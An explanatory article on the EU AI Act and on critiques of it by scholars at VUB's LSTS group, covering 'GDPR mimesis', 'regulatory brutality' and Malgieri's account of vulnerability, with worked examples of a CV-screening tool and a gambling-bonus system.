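# Critiques of the EU AI Act by scholars of the LSTS research group in Brussels

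## Who are the LSTS critics, and what does the AI Act do?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI systems and models. It bans a few uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for others, and lets regulators fine companies that break the rules. The European Commission published its proposal ("the draft") in April 2021. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position in December 2022, and the European Parliament adopted its own in June 2023. According to European Sources Online, negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023, and the Act appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024. Lawmakers amended it in July 2026.

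Some of the Act's early academic critics work or have worked at LSTS (Law, Science, Technology and Society), a research group at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB). They write as individuals and do not always agree. Several of their best-known texts concern the draft Act, which lawmakers then revised for three years.

### The scholars

LSTS describes itself as an interdisciplinary group studying how law, science, technology, ethics and society connect. The *Law, Science, Technology & Society* entry on researchportal.be lists 64 current researchers, including Paul De Hert, a VUB law professor who works on human rights, privacy and criminal law. His regular co-author, Vagelis Papakonstantinou, is also a VUB law professor and specialises in data protection and cybersecurity. The two argue that the EU now models its technology laws on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its 2016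 law on the use of personal data.

Mireille Hildebrandt, a lawyer and philosopher, was a research professor at VUB, working on the relation between law and computing. Gloria González Fuster is a research professor there and works mainly on the history and meaning of data protection rights.

Gianclaudio Malgieri, now an associate professor at Leiden University in the Netherlands, wrote a doctorate at LSTS and has co-directed the Brussels Privacy Hub, a VUB research centre on privacy and data protection. Malgieri mainly studies vulnerability, meaning which people a law should treat as especially exposed to harm.

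### What the Act regulates

Article 5 lists the prohibited practices. An employer may not, for instance, use software that infers employees' emotions from their faces, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, added bans on systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and on systems that make child sexual abuse material. A provider who never intended such output still breaks the ban if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards.

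Most of the Act's text concerns high-risk systems, which Article 6 divides into two groups. The first group falls under the EU product laws listed in Annex I. An AI system is in this group if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside assessment. Software that controls the dose in a hospital infusion pump is an example. The second group is systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which span eight areas, including education, border control and employment.

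Article 50 adds transparency duties. A company that builds a customer-service chatbot must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and makers of image or text generators must mark the output so that software can detect its origin. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a note by the law firm COBALT, reports that the Commission has issued guidelines on these duties and that there is a voluntary code of practice on marking.

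A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Their developers must keep technical documentation and give separate information to firms that build on the model. A summary by EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency, lists annexes for both. A software firm that builds a recruitment tool on another company's language model should therefore receive an account of what that model can and cannot do. Developers have further duties, including safety testing and incident reporting, if their model has "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations.

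These categories overlap. A chatbot that interviews and scores job applicants is a high-risk system, has to disclose that it is a machine, and may run on a general-purpose model.

### A CV-screening tool, from vendor to applicant

Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads CVs and ranks candidates. An employer buys it, and someone applies for a job there.

The software company is the provider, because it developed the tool and sells it under its own name. It must first determine whether the tool is high-risk. In its published examples, the European Commission treats ranking tools as high-risk under Annex III, even where recruiters can override the result, because the scores "serve as a primary input for decision-making". Software that only sorts the information in CVs into a searchable database is exempt, as is a program that schedules interviews, because both perform a narrow task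 with no real influence on who gets the job. But a tool that profiles people cannot use this exemption, and a tool that evaluates candidates from their personal data generally does profile them.

Before selling the ranking tool, the company has to:

- run a risk-management process and check its training data for bias;
- write technical documentation and instructions for use;
- build in automatic logs and the means for a human to supervise the tool;
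- test for accuracy, robustness and security.

The company then carries out a conformity assessment, the check that the system meets these requirements. For a CV tool, the company does this itself. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently require assessment by an outside body, as recital 43 of the Digital Omnibus confirms. The company signs a declaration, affixes the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database.

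The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority (the draft had called it the "user"). Under Article 26 it must follow the instructions, put a competent person with real authority in charge of oversight, and keep the logs for at least six months. If it controls the input data, it must ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. If the system seems to endanger people's health, safety or rights, the employer must stop using it and alert the provider and the authorities. It must also tell applicants that it is using the system on them. If it will use the system on employees, for example in promotions, it must inform them and their representatives.

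Article 27 also requires public bodies, and some private deployers such as companies providing public services, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. A city council would need one before using a CV tool to hire clerks, but an ordinary private employer would not.

An employer that turns a general chatbot into a CV-ranking system may become the provider under Article 25, with all the provider's duties. The chatbot's original maker must then help with documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk use. This duty to help was already in the 2024 text, and the Digital Omnibus specified what it includes. For a CV tool, it applies from 2 December 2027, like the other high-risk duties.

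The applicant, as the affected person, has rights but no duties under the Act. Applicants have a right to be told about the tool, and a rejected applicant can complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products and, under the Act, AI systems. Article 86 adds a right to an explanation where a decision based on the tool's output significantly affects the applicant. According to *Deployer obligations*, a guide from the Austrian communications regulator RTR, the employer must give a clear and meaningful account of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The applicant does not get the provider's technical file. The applicant also keeps any rights under the GDPR, including the protections against decisions made solely by automated means.

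### Product safety and data protection

The company's duties in this example come largely from product-safety law, and the applicant's rights have more in common with data protection.

EU product law works roughly the same way for toys, lifts and medical devices. Legislation sets the essential requirements, and European standards bodies translate them into technical standards. A product that follows the standards is legally presumed to comply. The manufacturer assesses the product, or has it assessed by an accredited outside organisation (a "notified body"), then affixes the CE mark and may sell it throughout the EU. Market surveillance authorities can later inspect it and order its withdrawal. Recital 9 of the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) expressly places the rules for high-risk AI within this framework. The framework centres on the product and its maker, and people harmed by the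 product mostly have to rely on other law, such as the rules on liability.

Data protection law focuses on the person whose data someone uses. The GDPR gives that person, the "data subject", rights to see, correct and sometimes erase the data. It assigns duties to the "controller", who decides why and how to use the data, and to the "processor", who handles them on the controller's behalf. Both must follow broad principles. For example, a controller should collect data for a stated purpose, and only as much as that purpose requires. National data protection authorities, independent of government, supervise the system and hear complaints.

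The Act's legal basis also draws on both traditions. Its preamble cites Article 114 of the EU treaty, the power to harmonise the single market, and Article 16, the power to protect personal data, though recital 3 limits the use of Article 16 to certain police uses of AI. Recital 10 leaves the GDPR and its authorities in place. The employer in the example is therefore likely to be a deployer under the AI Act and a controller under the GDPR, and to answer to a separate regulator under each. Article 4a, added in 2026, links the two laws unusually directly by letting providers and deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias.

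### Authorities and fines

National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authorities. The European Commission alone supervises general-purpose AI models, through its AI Office.

The Digital Omnibus also widened the AI Office's remit over finished systems. The Office now has exclusive competence where the same company or corporate group develops both the model and the system built on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and Annex I products. It also supervises AI within very large online platforms and search engines. The vendor of the CV tool therefore answers to the AI Office if it built the tool on its own general-purpose model, but to a national authority if it used a competitor's. The employer stays under national supervision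 in both cases, unless it belongs to the vendor's group.

The AI Office can demand information, inspect premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. When a national authority asks it to look into a system that the Office supervises, the Office has four months to announce whether it will act.

Article 99 caps fines at a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The caps are €35 million or 7% for prohibited practices, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities misleading information. Article 101 caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at €15 million or 3%. A CV-tool vendor with a turnover of €2 billion that ignored the high-risk requirements would risk a fine of up to €60 million.

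For smaller firms, the maximum fine is the lower of the two figures. The Omnibus extended this rule to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise. The extension does not cover fines for prohibited practices. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine for breaching the high-risk rules fell from €15 million to €3 million.

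### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

Under the 2024 text, the duties for Annex III systems would have started on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days earlier, and postponed them. Its recitals give two main reasons: the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities. Article 113 and the transitional rules in Article 111 now produce these dates:

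| Date | What applies |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | Original bans in Article 5 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; the Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new bans; marking of output by generators already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems under Annex III, including CV tools |
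| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems under Annex I |

So in December 2026 neither the vendor nor the employer in the example has to meet the high-risk duties yet. The applicant's right to an explanation formally starts earlier, but it depends on a high-risk classification whose rules begin only in December 2027, so in practice the right probably starts then too.

A vendor that lawfully sells the first copy of a tool before 2 December 2027 can keep selling it afterwards without meeting the requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

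### The main texts and the versions they address

- November 2020: Papakonstantinou and De Hert, on the European Law Blog, criticise the Parliament's refusal to support legal personality for AI. The target is the Parliament's resolution of October 2020; there was no draft yet.
- July 2021: the same authors, on the same blog, coin "act-ification", "GDPR mimesis" and "regulatory brutality" for habits they see in EU lawmaking. This concerns the draft.
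- 2021: Hildebrandt publishes a brief commentary on the Commission's proposal, again the draft.
- 2024: Malgieri writes on human vulnerability in the AI Act, addressing the final law.
- May 2026: Malgieri and González Fuster, with Alessandro Mantelero and Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna, edit *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026), a 728-page thematic commentary on the final law. Three of its 37 chapters have VUB authors: Nathan Genicot on social scoring, González Fuster on the Act and the GDPR, and Gianmarco Gori on product liability. Malgieri wrote on the Act's objectives and on its relation to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and co-wrote the chapter on the right to explanation with Margot Kaminski. A companion website follows later changes, including the Omnibus.

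## Does the AI Act copy the GDPR?

Papakonstantinou and De Hert argue that the draft AI Act copied the GDPR. Papakonstantinou described "act-ification" on the European Law Blog in January 2021. A joint post on 1 April, three weeks before the Commission published its proposal, introduced "GDPR mimesis", and a post in July added "regulatory brutality". *The Regulation of Digital Technologies in the EU* (Papakonstantinou and De Hert, 2022), a journal article, brought the three ideas together, and a book with the same title followed in 2024. They argue that all three habits show a more confident EU, which now writes technology law for the whole continent, whereas it once mostly harmonised member states' existing laws.

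### Act-ification

Most EU laws have only a number and a long description. Since about 2020, the Commission has added a short name in brackets to the official title of almost every digital regulation it proposes, and the name nearly always ends in "Act". The word has no legal effect. The AI Act is a regulation, one of the five types of legal instrument listed in Article 288 of the EU treaty, alongside directives, decisions, recommendations and opinions.

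The EU's own drafting manual, the Joint Practical Guide, advises against giving laws short titles because they are "less useful" in a system where every law already has a number. The legal services of the Commission, Council and Parliament first drafted the guide in 2000, and Heinemann (2022) cites it in *Act remarks on short titles of EU legislation*.

Papakonstantinou and De Hert approve of the names anyway. They observe that the EU gives them to regulations, which apply directly in every member state, but seldom to directives, which each state must first turn into national law. In 2016, for example, the EU adopted the GDPR together with a directive on police use of personal data, but gave only the GDPR an official short name. They argue that people who can rely on an EU law directly need to know what to call it, and they cite a 2019 survey in which more than two thirds of Europeans had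 heard of the GDPR. The survey is weak evidence for using the word "Act", since the GDPR's name does not contain it. Svobodová, in *"Acts" and "Laws" of the European Union*, asks whether the new names are a step towards a federal EU without a change to the treaties.

### The test for GDPR mimesis

Papakonstantinou and De Hert use "mimesis" to mean imitation. They look for resemblance in definitions, substance and institutions. They require all three because many laws have special definitions or set up an agency without imitating the GDPR.

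These scholars read the GDPR as having controllers act on passive data subjects, directly or through processors, through one defined activity, the processing of data. In their view, a law that copies the GDPR has a similar set of roles. It also combines general principles with rules for specific cases, and has its own system of supervision, comparable to the national data protection authorities and the European Data Protection Board that links them.

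The authors match the provider in the draft AI Act to the controller in the GDPR. They treat importers, distributors and authorised representatives as the intermediaries, "users" as the passive recipients, and the use of an AI system as the common activity. Their evidence that the draft copies the GDPR's substance includes the exemption for personal, non-professional use, the declarations of conformity and codes of conduct, the register of high-risk systems, and the duty of providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Accountability is perhaps the most important item for them. Under the GDPR a controller must comply and be able to prove it, and they find the same idea in the draft's duties to give authorities evidence of conformity. Among the institutions, they point to the national supervisory authorities and the European AI Board that would coordinate them.

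The authors think lawmakers turn to the GDPR when they want to protect individuals from technology. They note that only three of the draft's 85 articles were about supporting innovation. That count is weak evidence of the draft's purpose, because its main legal basis was the EU's power over the single market, and one of its declared aims was to stop member states from fragmenting that market.

They mostly regard the copying as a mistake. The same business might have one role under the GDPR, another under the Data Governance Act (a 2022 law on data sharing) and a third under the AI Act, with overlapping duties. This already happens with security, where data protection law and cybersecurity law each have their own requirements. Every new law also brings more agencies. They cite the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who held that rules should be clear, free of contradictions and possible to obey,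 and they expect confusion when laws with different aims share one form.

Their most practical objection is that if a new law sets up an authority that resembles the GDPR's but has weaker powers, people will expect help that it cannot give. Europeans have learned from the GDPR that a public body can hear their complaint and fine the offender. The draft gave some grounds for this worry. The larger data protection authorities employ hundreds of people, but Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) report in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Commission expected enforcement to need between 1 and 25 extra full-time staff at member-state level.

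### Problems with the comparison

The weakest match is between the draft's "user" and the GDPR's data subject. In the CV example, the user was the employer, who had to follow the instructions and monitor the tool. The applicant was in the data subject's position, but the draft gave applicants no role. Hildebrandt (2021), in *The proposal for an EU AI Act of 21 April 2021*, described the draft's users in passing as "not being end-users". Papakonstantinou and De Hert concede in a footnote that the draft, unlike the GDPR, gave users no rights. This is a large concession because their own description of the GDPR model includes rights such as access and rectification.

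The mismatch may go back to the April 2021 post *Post GDPR EU laws and their GDPR mimesis*, which examined the European Parliament's October 2020 proposal. That proposal had separate roles for users, developers and deployers, which the post matched to data subjects, controllers and processors. In the Commission's draft, the "user" was the deployer, so there was no separate deployer role. The authors kept the old match in 2022 and listed "developer" as a role under the AI Act, though that word came from Parliament's text.

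Their treatment of the Data Governance Act raises a similar doubt. In 2021 they matched its "data holders" to the GDPR's data subjects and its "data users" to controllers. In 2022 they reversed these matches without explaining why. If the same roles can be matched to the GDPR's either way, resemblance between definitions is too easy to find.

They also changed their position on the Digital Services Act. In the European Law Blog post, they treated it as a counterexample with "not a trace" of the GDPR's scheme, because it built on the e-Commerce Directive of 2000. A year later they counted it as a partial case, since it has national coordinators, a rule on which country's authority takes the lead, and a European board. This revision is easier to defend because they give reasons and do not claim that the law passes the whole test. But it weakens the institutional part of the test. If laws with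 different origins have national authorities and a European board, finding both in the AI Act is limited evidence that lawmakers copied the GDPR as a whole.

### Product law as the model

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius trace much of the draft's wording to a different source, a 2008 Decision with model provisions for EU product laws. The Decision belongs to the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common scheme for product rules. On this reading the provider is a manufacturer, and most of the supposed borrowings from the GDPR have a closer relative in product law:

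| In the draft AI Act | Parallel in data protection law | Parallel in product law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provider | Controller | Manufacturer |
| Importer, distributor, authorised representative | Processor | The same three roles |
| User | Data subject | None |
| Declaration of conformity | Certification | Declaration of conformity |
| Register of high-risk systems | Duty to notify authorities, which the GDPR ended | Medical-device database |
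| National supervisory authority | Data protection authority | Market surveillance authority |
| AI Board | European Data Protection Board | Union Product Compliance Network |

The register fits the thesis badly. The paper itself mentions, when discussing the Data Governance Act, that notification was normal in data protection from 1995 until the GDPR abolished it.

Papakonstantinou and De Hert answer the product-law reading in a footnote. They accept the "external similarities" but consider the GDPR's rights-based approach "unmissable", because product law has no principle of accountability, does not oblige authorities to be "impartial and objective", and has a network of authorities that looks nothing like the AI Board.

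The first two reasons are weak. For accountability, they cite draft Articles 23 and 26(5), which required providers and importers to give authorities the documents that demonstrate conformity, but the 2008 Decision contains nearly the same duty for manufacturers and importers. EU market surveillance law has also required authorities to work independently and impartially since 2008. The point about the Board is stronger, although the AI Board could only advise, while the GDPR's board can bind national authorities. They had treated this same difference as important in their April 2021 post, when they compared the GDPR's board with the Data Governance Act's.

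A comparison with the GDPR alone also cannot establish which model the drafters used. The authors deliberately leave aside partial resemblances to other laws, such as the one between the draft's ban on manipulation and EU consumer law.

Product law also accounts for only part of the draft AI Act. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that the draft placed duties on users after installation or first use, which earlier laws in the New Legislative Framework never did. These duties are also why the draft needed an exemption for private use, which the GDPR has too. They see only the high-risk chapter as product regulation and describe the whole draft as "stitched together" from product safety, fundamental rights, surveillance and consumer law.

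### The same test on the final Act

The definitions in the Act as adopted in 2024 are further from those in the GDPR. Lawmakers renamed the "user" the "deployer", so readers are much less likely to mistake this role for the GDPR's data subject. The scope clause now mentions "affected persons", but the 68 definitions in Article 3 do not include them. The provider is also a poor match for the GDPR's controller in practice. In the CV example, the controller is normally the employer, who is the deployer under the Act. The software vendor, which is the provider, may be a processor if it hosts the tool, or may have no role under the GDPR.

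The final Act is closer in substance to the GDPR than the original proposal was. Lawmakers added a complaint route, a right to explanation and the fundamental rights impact assessment, all of which resemble provisions in the GDPR. The right to explanation covers decisions that have legal effects or "similarly significantly" affect a person, which is the GDPR's wording on automated decisions. A deployer that has already carried out a data protection impact assessment can build on it for the fundamental rights assessment. Both laws also tie fines to worldwide turnover.

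The Act still lacks other parts of the GDPR. It gives affected people no right to correction, erasure or compensation, and it has no binding list of general principles. Parliament proposed such a list for all AI systems in June 2023, but the negotiators dropped it. The ethical principles behind it now appear only in recital 27.

The AI Act's institutions partly resemble the GDPR's. Market surveillance authorities handle most of the enforcement, but for most police, border and justice uses, member states must give this role to data protection authorities or bodies that meet the same conditions. The AI Board has one representative per member state, with the European Data Protection Supervisor as an observer. The Commission enforces part of the Act directly through the AI Office, a power it does not have under the GDPR.

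The 2022 article's test requires all three resemblances, so the final Act does not pass it, and the draft probably did not either. A narrower claim is better supported, namely that lawmakers started from product law and added protections from the GDPR as they negotiated. Much of the best evidence for the GDPR's influence therefore dates from after the article.

### Mimesis without integration

De Hert later made a different complaint in a book chapter, *Post-GDPR lawmaking in the Digital Data Society* (2023), asking whether the drafters of several recent laws integrated the GDPR, ignored it or merely imitated it. De Hert's answer is in the subtitle, "mimesis without integration". De Hert argues that new laws should connect carefully with the GDPR's rules and principles, because otherwise the boundaries of data protection law will not work properly.

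In *Data at the Boundaries of (European) Law*, the introduction to the same book, Catanzariti and Curtin (2023) summarise the causes of the imitation and list the cases: the first EU cybersecurity directive, the rules on drones, the Data Governance Act and the draft AI Act. De Hert attributes the imitation partly to the EU's preference for very general provisions, which courts and agencies must fill in later, and partly to the growth of EU agencies whose staff share the same knowledge and values. He also blames dependence on earlier legislative choices and a lack of creative legal thinking.

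This criticism is easier to apply to a single provision than the three-part test is, and parts of the final Act do fairly well on it. Examples of integration include the link between the two impact assessments, the rule that a provider's declaration of conformity must state compliance with the GDPR if the system processes personal data, and the 2026 provision on using sensitive data to correct bias. Supervision is less integrated, since the employer in the CV example still answers to separate regulators for one hiring tool.

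Other scholars have adopted this vocabulary for narrower purposes. Miadzvetskaya (2023), in *Data Governance Act*, uses "GDPR mimesis" in a study of a single mechanism, the limits on sending protected non-personal data abroad. Fiorentini (2025), in *Rethinking the Institutional Framework for the EU Data Regulations* (*Review of European Administrative Law*), finds "selective" mimesis in the Data Governance Act, the Data Act and the European Health Data Space Regulation. These laws imitate the GDPR's decentralised enforcement but differ from it in important institutional details, and Fiorentini expects problems similar to the GDPR's or worse. Fiorentini's proposed remedy includes a new European Data Agency. Papakonstantinou and De Hert would presumably be sceptical of this proposal, since they complain of too many agencies.

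The AI Act is not among Fiorentini's main cases, but "selective" describes it better than the all-or-nothing test does.

### Regulatory brutality

The authors ask readers not to take this term literally. They mean that the EU places a complete new legal system, with its own terms, procedures and authorities, on top of national law with little regard for how the two fit together. They do not accuse the EU of exceeding its powers. They accept that these laws respect subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where it can achieve a goal better than the member states can. National governments and the European Parliament also approve the laws.

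They attribute the problem to the order in which laws appear. Normally, member states legislate first and the EU then harmonises their laws. Data protection followed this order. When the EU adopted its first data protection directive in 1995, only Italy and Greece had no law on the subject. Newer digital fields have little national law to harmonise, so the EU regulates "in void" and member states must accommodate the new rules in their own legal systems.

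Belgium is their clearest example. It had enforced data protection through criminal penalties and civil lawsuits, and its data protection authority had no coercive powers. The GDPR forced it to adopt administrative enforcement and fines, which it had no experience with in this field. The example shows that adapting can be a real burden, but it does not fit the explanation very well, because the GDPR changed an existing system rather than filling a void. It also concerns the GDPR, and they offer nothing as concrete for the AI Act.

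They also overstate how rigid these laws are, writing that states have "not even the slightest space for flexibility". The draft AI Act already allowed courts to impose the fines where the national legal system works that way. It did not require new agencies either, and Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that the Commission did not expect states to create them automatically.

Some of the practical predictions have proved more accurate. One was that new agencies would be difficult to fit into national administrations, and another was that certification might take years to work while the market waited. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties because both the national authorities and the technical standards were late. European standards bodies are responsible for the standards, so clashes with national law do not explain that delay.

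Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius worry more about the national rules that EU law may displace. The draft imposed most of its duties on high-risk systems but purported to harmonise the rules for all AI systems. EU law could therefore stop a member state from limiting the carbon footprint of an ordinary AI product, even though the draft set no such limit. They are also unsure whether France could keep all its transparency rules for public-sector algorithms. Papakonstantinou and De Hert expressly set aside the question of how far states remain free to deviate from EU rules, and focus on how new EU rules work alongside existing national institutions.

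They do not want the EU to stop, and they accept some brutality as a "necessary evil" because technology changes quickly and other powers are also writing rules for it. They explain the brutality using a distinction from the legal scholar Roger Brownsword. A "regulatory-instrumentalist" sees rules as policy tools and judges them by their results, while a "coherentist" asks whether the rules form a consistent system. They assume that national law mostly developed in a coherentist spirit and that EU technology law is instrumentalist, so brutality occurs when the two meet.

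They argue that EU law must not damage the foundations of a national legal system. To enforce this limit, they suggest adding a new principle to the laws themselves or amending the EU treaty so that the Commission's duty to consult is tied to respect for national identities. A treaty change needs the agreement of every member state, so clauses in individual laws are the more realistic option. The final AI Act has a few such clauses. Article 2 lets member states keep or adopt rules on AI at work that are more favourable to workers, and Article 5 lets them restrict remote biometric identification further than the Act does.

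## Whom does the AI Act treat as vulnerable?

The AI Act bans systems that exploit certain vulnerable people and requires authorities to pay particular attention to vulnerable groups, but it never defines vulnerability. Gianclaudio Malgieri treats vulnerability as a matter of degree. In his view, anyone can be vulnerable, depending on the situation and on who has power over whom. The ban is narrower and lists the kinds of people it protects.

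### Dependency and power

Malgieri draws on the American legal theorist Martha Fineman. As Galli and Novelli (2024) explain in *The Many Meanings of Vulnerability in the AI Act*, Fineman traces vulnerability to the human body, which always exposes people to injury and misfortune. Society can reduce that risk but never remove it, so everyone depends on family, institutions and the state. Malgieri adds that dependency becomes more dangerous when one side of a relationship has much more power.

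The philosopher Florencia Luna describes vulnerability as layers that can overlap and change. A migrant with a steady job and a lawyer has fewer layers of vulnerability than one without papers.

Malgieri developed this approach in the 2023 book *Vulnerability and Data Protection Law*. EU consumer law had recognised "vulnerable consumers" since 2005, and the GDPR reflects a similar concern for people whose data others use. Malgieri asks what such people are vulnerable to, in which contexts and in relation to whom. For example, an office worker can easily refuse a shop's loyalty card but may not dare to refuse an employer's tracking app. According to Galli and Novelli, Malgieri wants organisations to consider vulnerability when they assess the risks of using data, which goes further than a ban on exploitation.

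### Two provisions compared

Malgieri applied the idea to the AI Act in May 2024, in *Human vulnerability in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a post on the Oxford University Press blog. He counts 16 references to human vulnerability, but none of the Act's 68 definitions covers the term. Galli and Novelli count 19 references, and *Vulnerability*, a post on the blog Transformative Private Law, gives 25. The counts probably differ because the Act also uses the word for security flaws in software.

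One of Malgieri's examples is doubtful. He writes that deployers must analyse vulnerabilities in the fundamental rights impact assessment, but Galli and Novelli point out that lawmakers dropped Parliament's reference to vulnerable groups from the article on that assessment. Deployers only have to identify which categories of people the system is likely to affect.

His main argument compares Article 7(2)(h), one of the criteria the Commission considers before it adds a use to the high-risk list in Annex III, with Article 5(1)(b), the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities.

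| | Article 7(2)(h), new high-risk uses | Article 5(1)(b), the ban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People concerned | Those "in a vulnerable position in relation to the deployer" | A person or "a specific group of persons" |
| Sources of vulnerability | "status, authority, knowledge, economic or social circumstances, or age" | "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation" |
| Other sources possible? | Yes: the list begins "in particular" | No: the vulnerability must be "due to" one of these |
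| Unequal power | "imbalance of power" | No reference |
| Type of judgement | "the extent to which" | Yes or no |

Article 7(2)(h) is close to Malgieri's concept of vulnerability. He notes that a "vulnerable position" describes people's situation rather than who they are. He also infers that vulnerability rests on unequal power, but the wording is less clear, because it refers to an imbalance of power *or* a vulnerable position, as if these were different things. The article's list also omits disability, which the ban includes, although "in particular" lets the Commission consider it anyway.

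This broader provision gives nobody a right. Galli and Novelli note that it only guides the Commission, and only within the eight areas Annex III already covers. They hope courts will also use it to interpret the high-risk rules. Bello y Villarino (2025), in *Civil Law Remedies as Tools for Regulatory Guidance and Enforcement*, thinks it offers little help with the ban. How much more a use affects some groups than others is a question of degree, which a regulator can consider when classifying the use as high-risk, but a system is either prohibited or not.

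### People outside the ban

Malgieri finds several groups missing from Article 5(1)(b): employees, patients without disabilities, people with addictions, and victims of gender-based violence. Elsewhere in the Act, the high-risk rules and the ban on inferring emotions at work help employees, and the new ban on non-consensual sexual images protects some victims of gender-based violence. The Act has no comparable rule for people with addictions.

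Malgieri thinks lawmakers probably kept the list short because companies must be able to foresee what a ban covers. He objects that companies cannot foresee what "social or economic situation" covers. Recital 29 gives only two examples, people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities. Malgieri would add people on lower incomes, migrants, LGBTIA+ people, and political, linguistic and racial minorities.

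His two complaints are hard to satisfy together. Lawmakers could name more groups and still keep the ban predictable. But if the ban depended on context and unequal power, as his own concept does, companies would find it harder to know in advance whether they were breaking it.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that Parliament's amendments added the phrase to the Commission's draft, which had named only age and disability. The Commission has since interpreted the phrase in its *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) reports that the Commission formally adopted guidelines on the bans that July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

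The Commission reads a "specific" situation as a legal status or membership of a vulnerable social or economic group. It mainly means lasting characteristics, but accepts that temporary unemployment, over-indebtedness or migration status may count. Loneliness does not count, because anyone can experience it. A lender that uses AI to advertise predatory loans in low-income postcodes could therefore break the ban, but a shop that targets customers by phone model would not, even though phone model is related to income.

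### A compulsive gambler, before and after debt

Suppose a betting company uses an AI system to predict when each customer is most likely to bet again, and sends a bonus offer at that moment. One customer is a 40-year-old compulsive gambler with a good salary and some savings. Under the guidelines, the ban applies only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. **Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.** The company uses one.
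2. **The system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.** The system exploits the customer's compulsion, which has nothing to do with her age or finances. Malgieri rules out disability, because the Act borrows a definition that requires a long-term impairment. That seems too categorical. The definition includes mental impairments that hinder equal participation in society, so a severe and lasting gambling disorder might qualify. Many gamblers would not meet it.
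3. **The exploitation has the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour.** The customer places many bets that she would not have placed without the offers. The company need not have intended this, but the effect must be substantial.
4. **The changed behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.** She loses most of her savings over several months and becomes anxious. The Commission counts both financial and psychological harm, and considers cumulative effects.

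The ban also requires a plausible causal link from the exploitation to the behaviour and from the behaviour to the harm. This case has such a link, but the ban probably does not apply because the second condition is not met.

A regulator could turn to Article 5(1)(a), the ban on manipulative techniques, which the Commission says may protect other vulnerable groups. It would then have to prove that the timed offers are subliminal, deceptive or purposefully manipulative, and that they appreciably impair the customer's ability to make an informed decision. Article 5(1)(b) does not require proof of such impairment. The company would reply that personalised advertising is not manipulative in itself, which is also the Commission's position in its guidelines.

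A year later the customer has spent her savings and owes more than she can repay. Over-indebtedness may be a specific economic situation, so the second condition could now be met. But the vulnerability the system exploits must be due to the debt. This is fairly easy to show if the system reacts to refused card payments and promises her a chance to win her money back. If it uses the same signals as before, the company can argue that the system exploits a compulsion she had before the debt. The regulator could answer that debt makes her desperate and therefore more likely to accept. The guidelines contain similar reasoning about predatory loans, where "possible despair" makes poor people susceptible.

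The same system may therefore be lawful while the customer is losing her savings and become unlawful only after they are gone. In both periods the company knows when she is least able to resist, which supports Malgieri's criticism. Article 7(2)(h) mentions unequal knowledge, but it would not help her either, because gambling is not among the areas in Annex III.

Bello y Villarino reads the ban more broadly. He emphasises the words "any of the vulnerabilities" and thinks they could cover earlier addictions, personality traits, or a moment of weakness such as the anniversary of a relative's death. This reading would protect the gambler from the start, but it gives little weight to the words "due to", and the Commission's interpretation excludes it.

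His evidence of the problem comes from the Australian Ad Observatory, a research project to which volunteers donate the Facebook advertisements they see. The researchers found advertisements for BitStarz, an offshore casino that Australian law prohibits, aimed at users in Australia. They also argue that platforms' algorithms learn to show gambling advertisements when people are most susceptible, for instance during major sporting events. The donated advertisements are better evidence of the unlawful targeting by country than of this claim about timing. Such cases are hard to prove because usually only the recipient sees a personalised advertisement.

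### Is everyone vulnerable?

Galli and Novelli want a wider concept of vulnerability than Malgieri's. They accept that the Act recognises unequal power, but complain that it does not explain what AI contributes to it. People who need welfare benefits depend on the welfare office whether or not it uses AI, whereas a chatbot's design can create a new dependency. They therefore argue that every interaction between a person and an AI system involves some vulnerability. The degree depends on the system's purpose, where people use it, how autonomous it is, how it communicates and what it looks like. A therapy chatbot that someone talks to at home every night creates more vulnerability than a search tool in a library.

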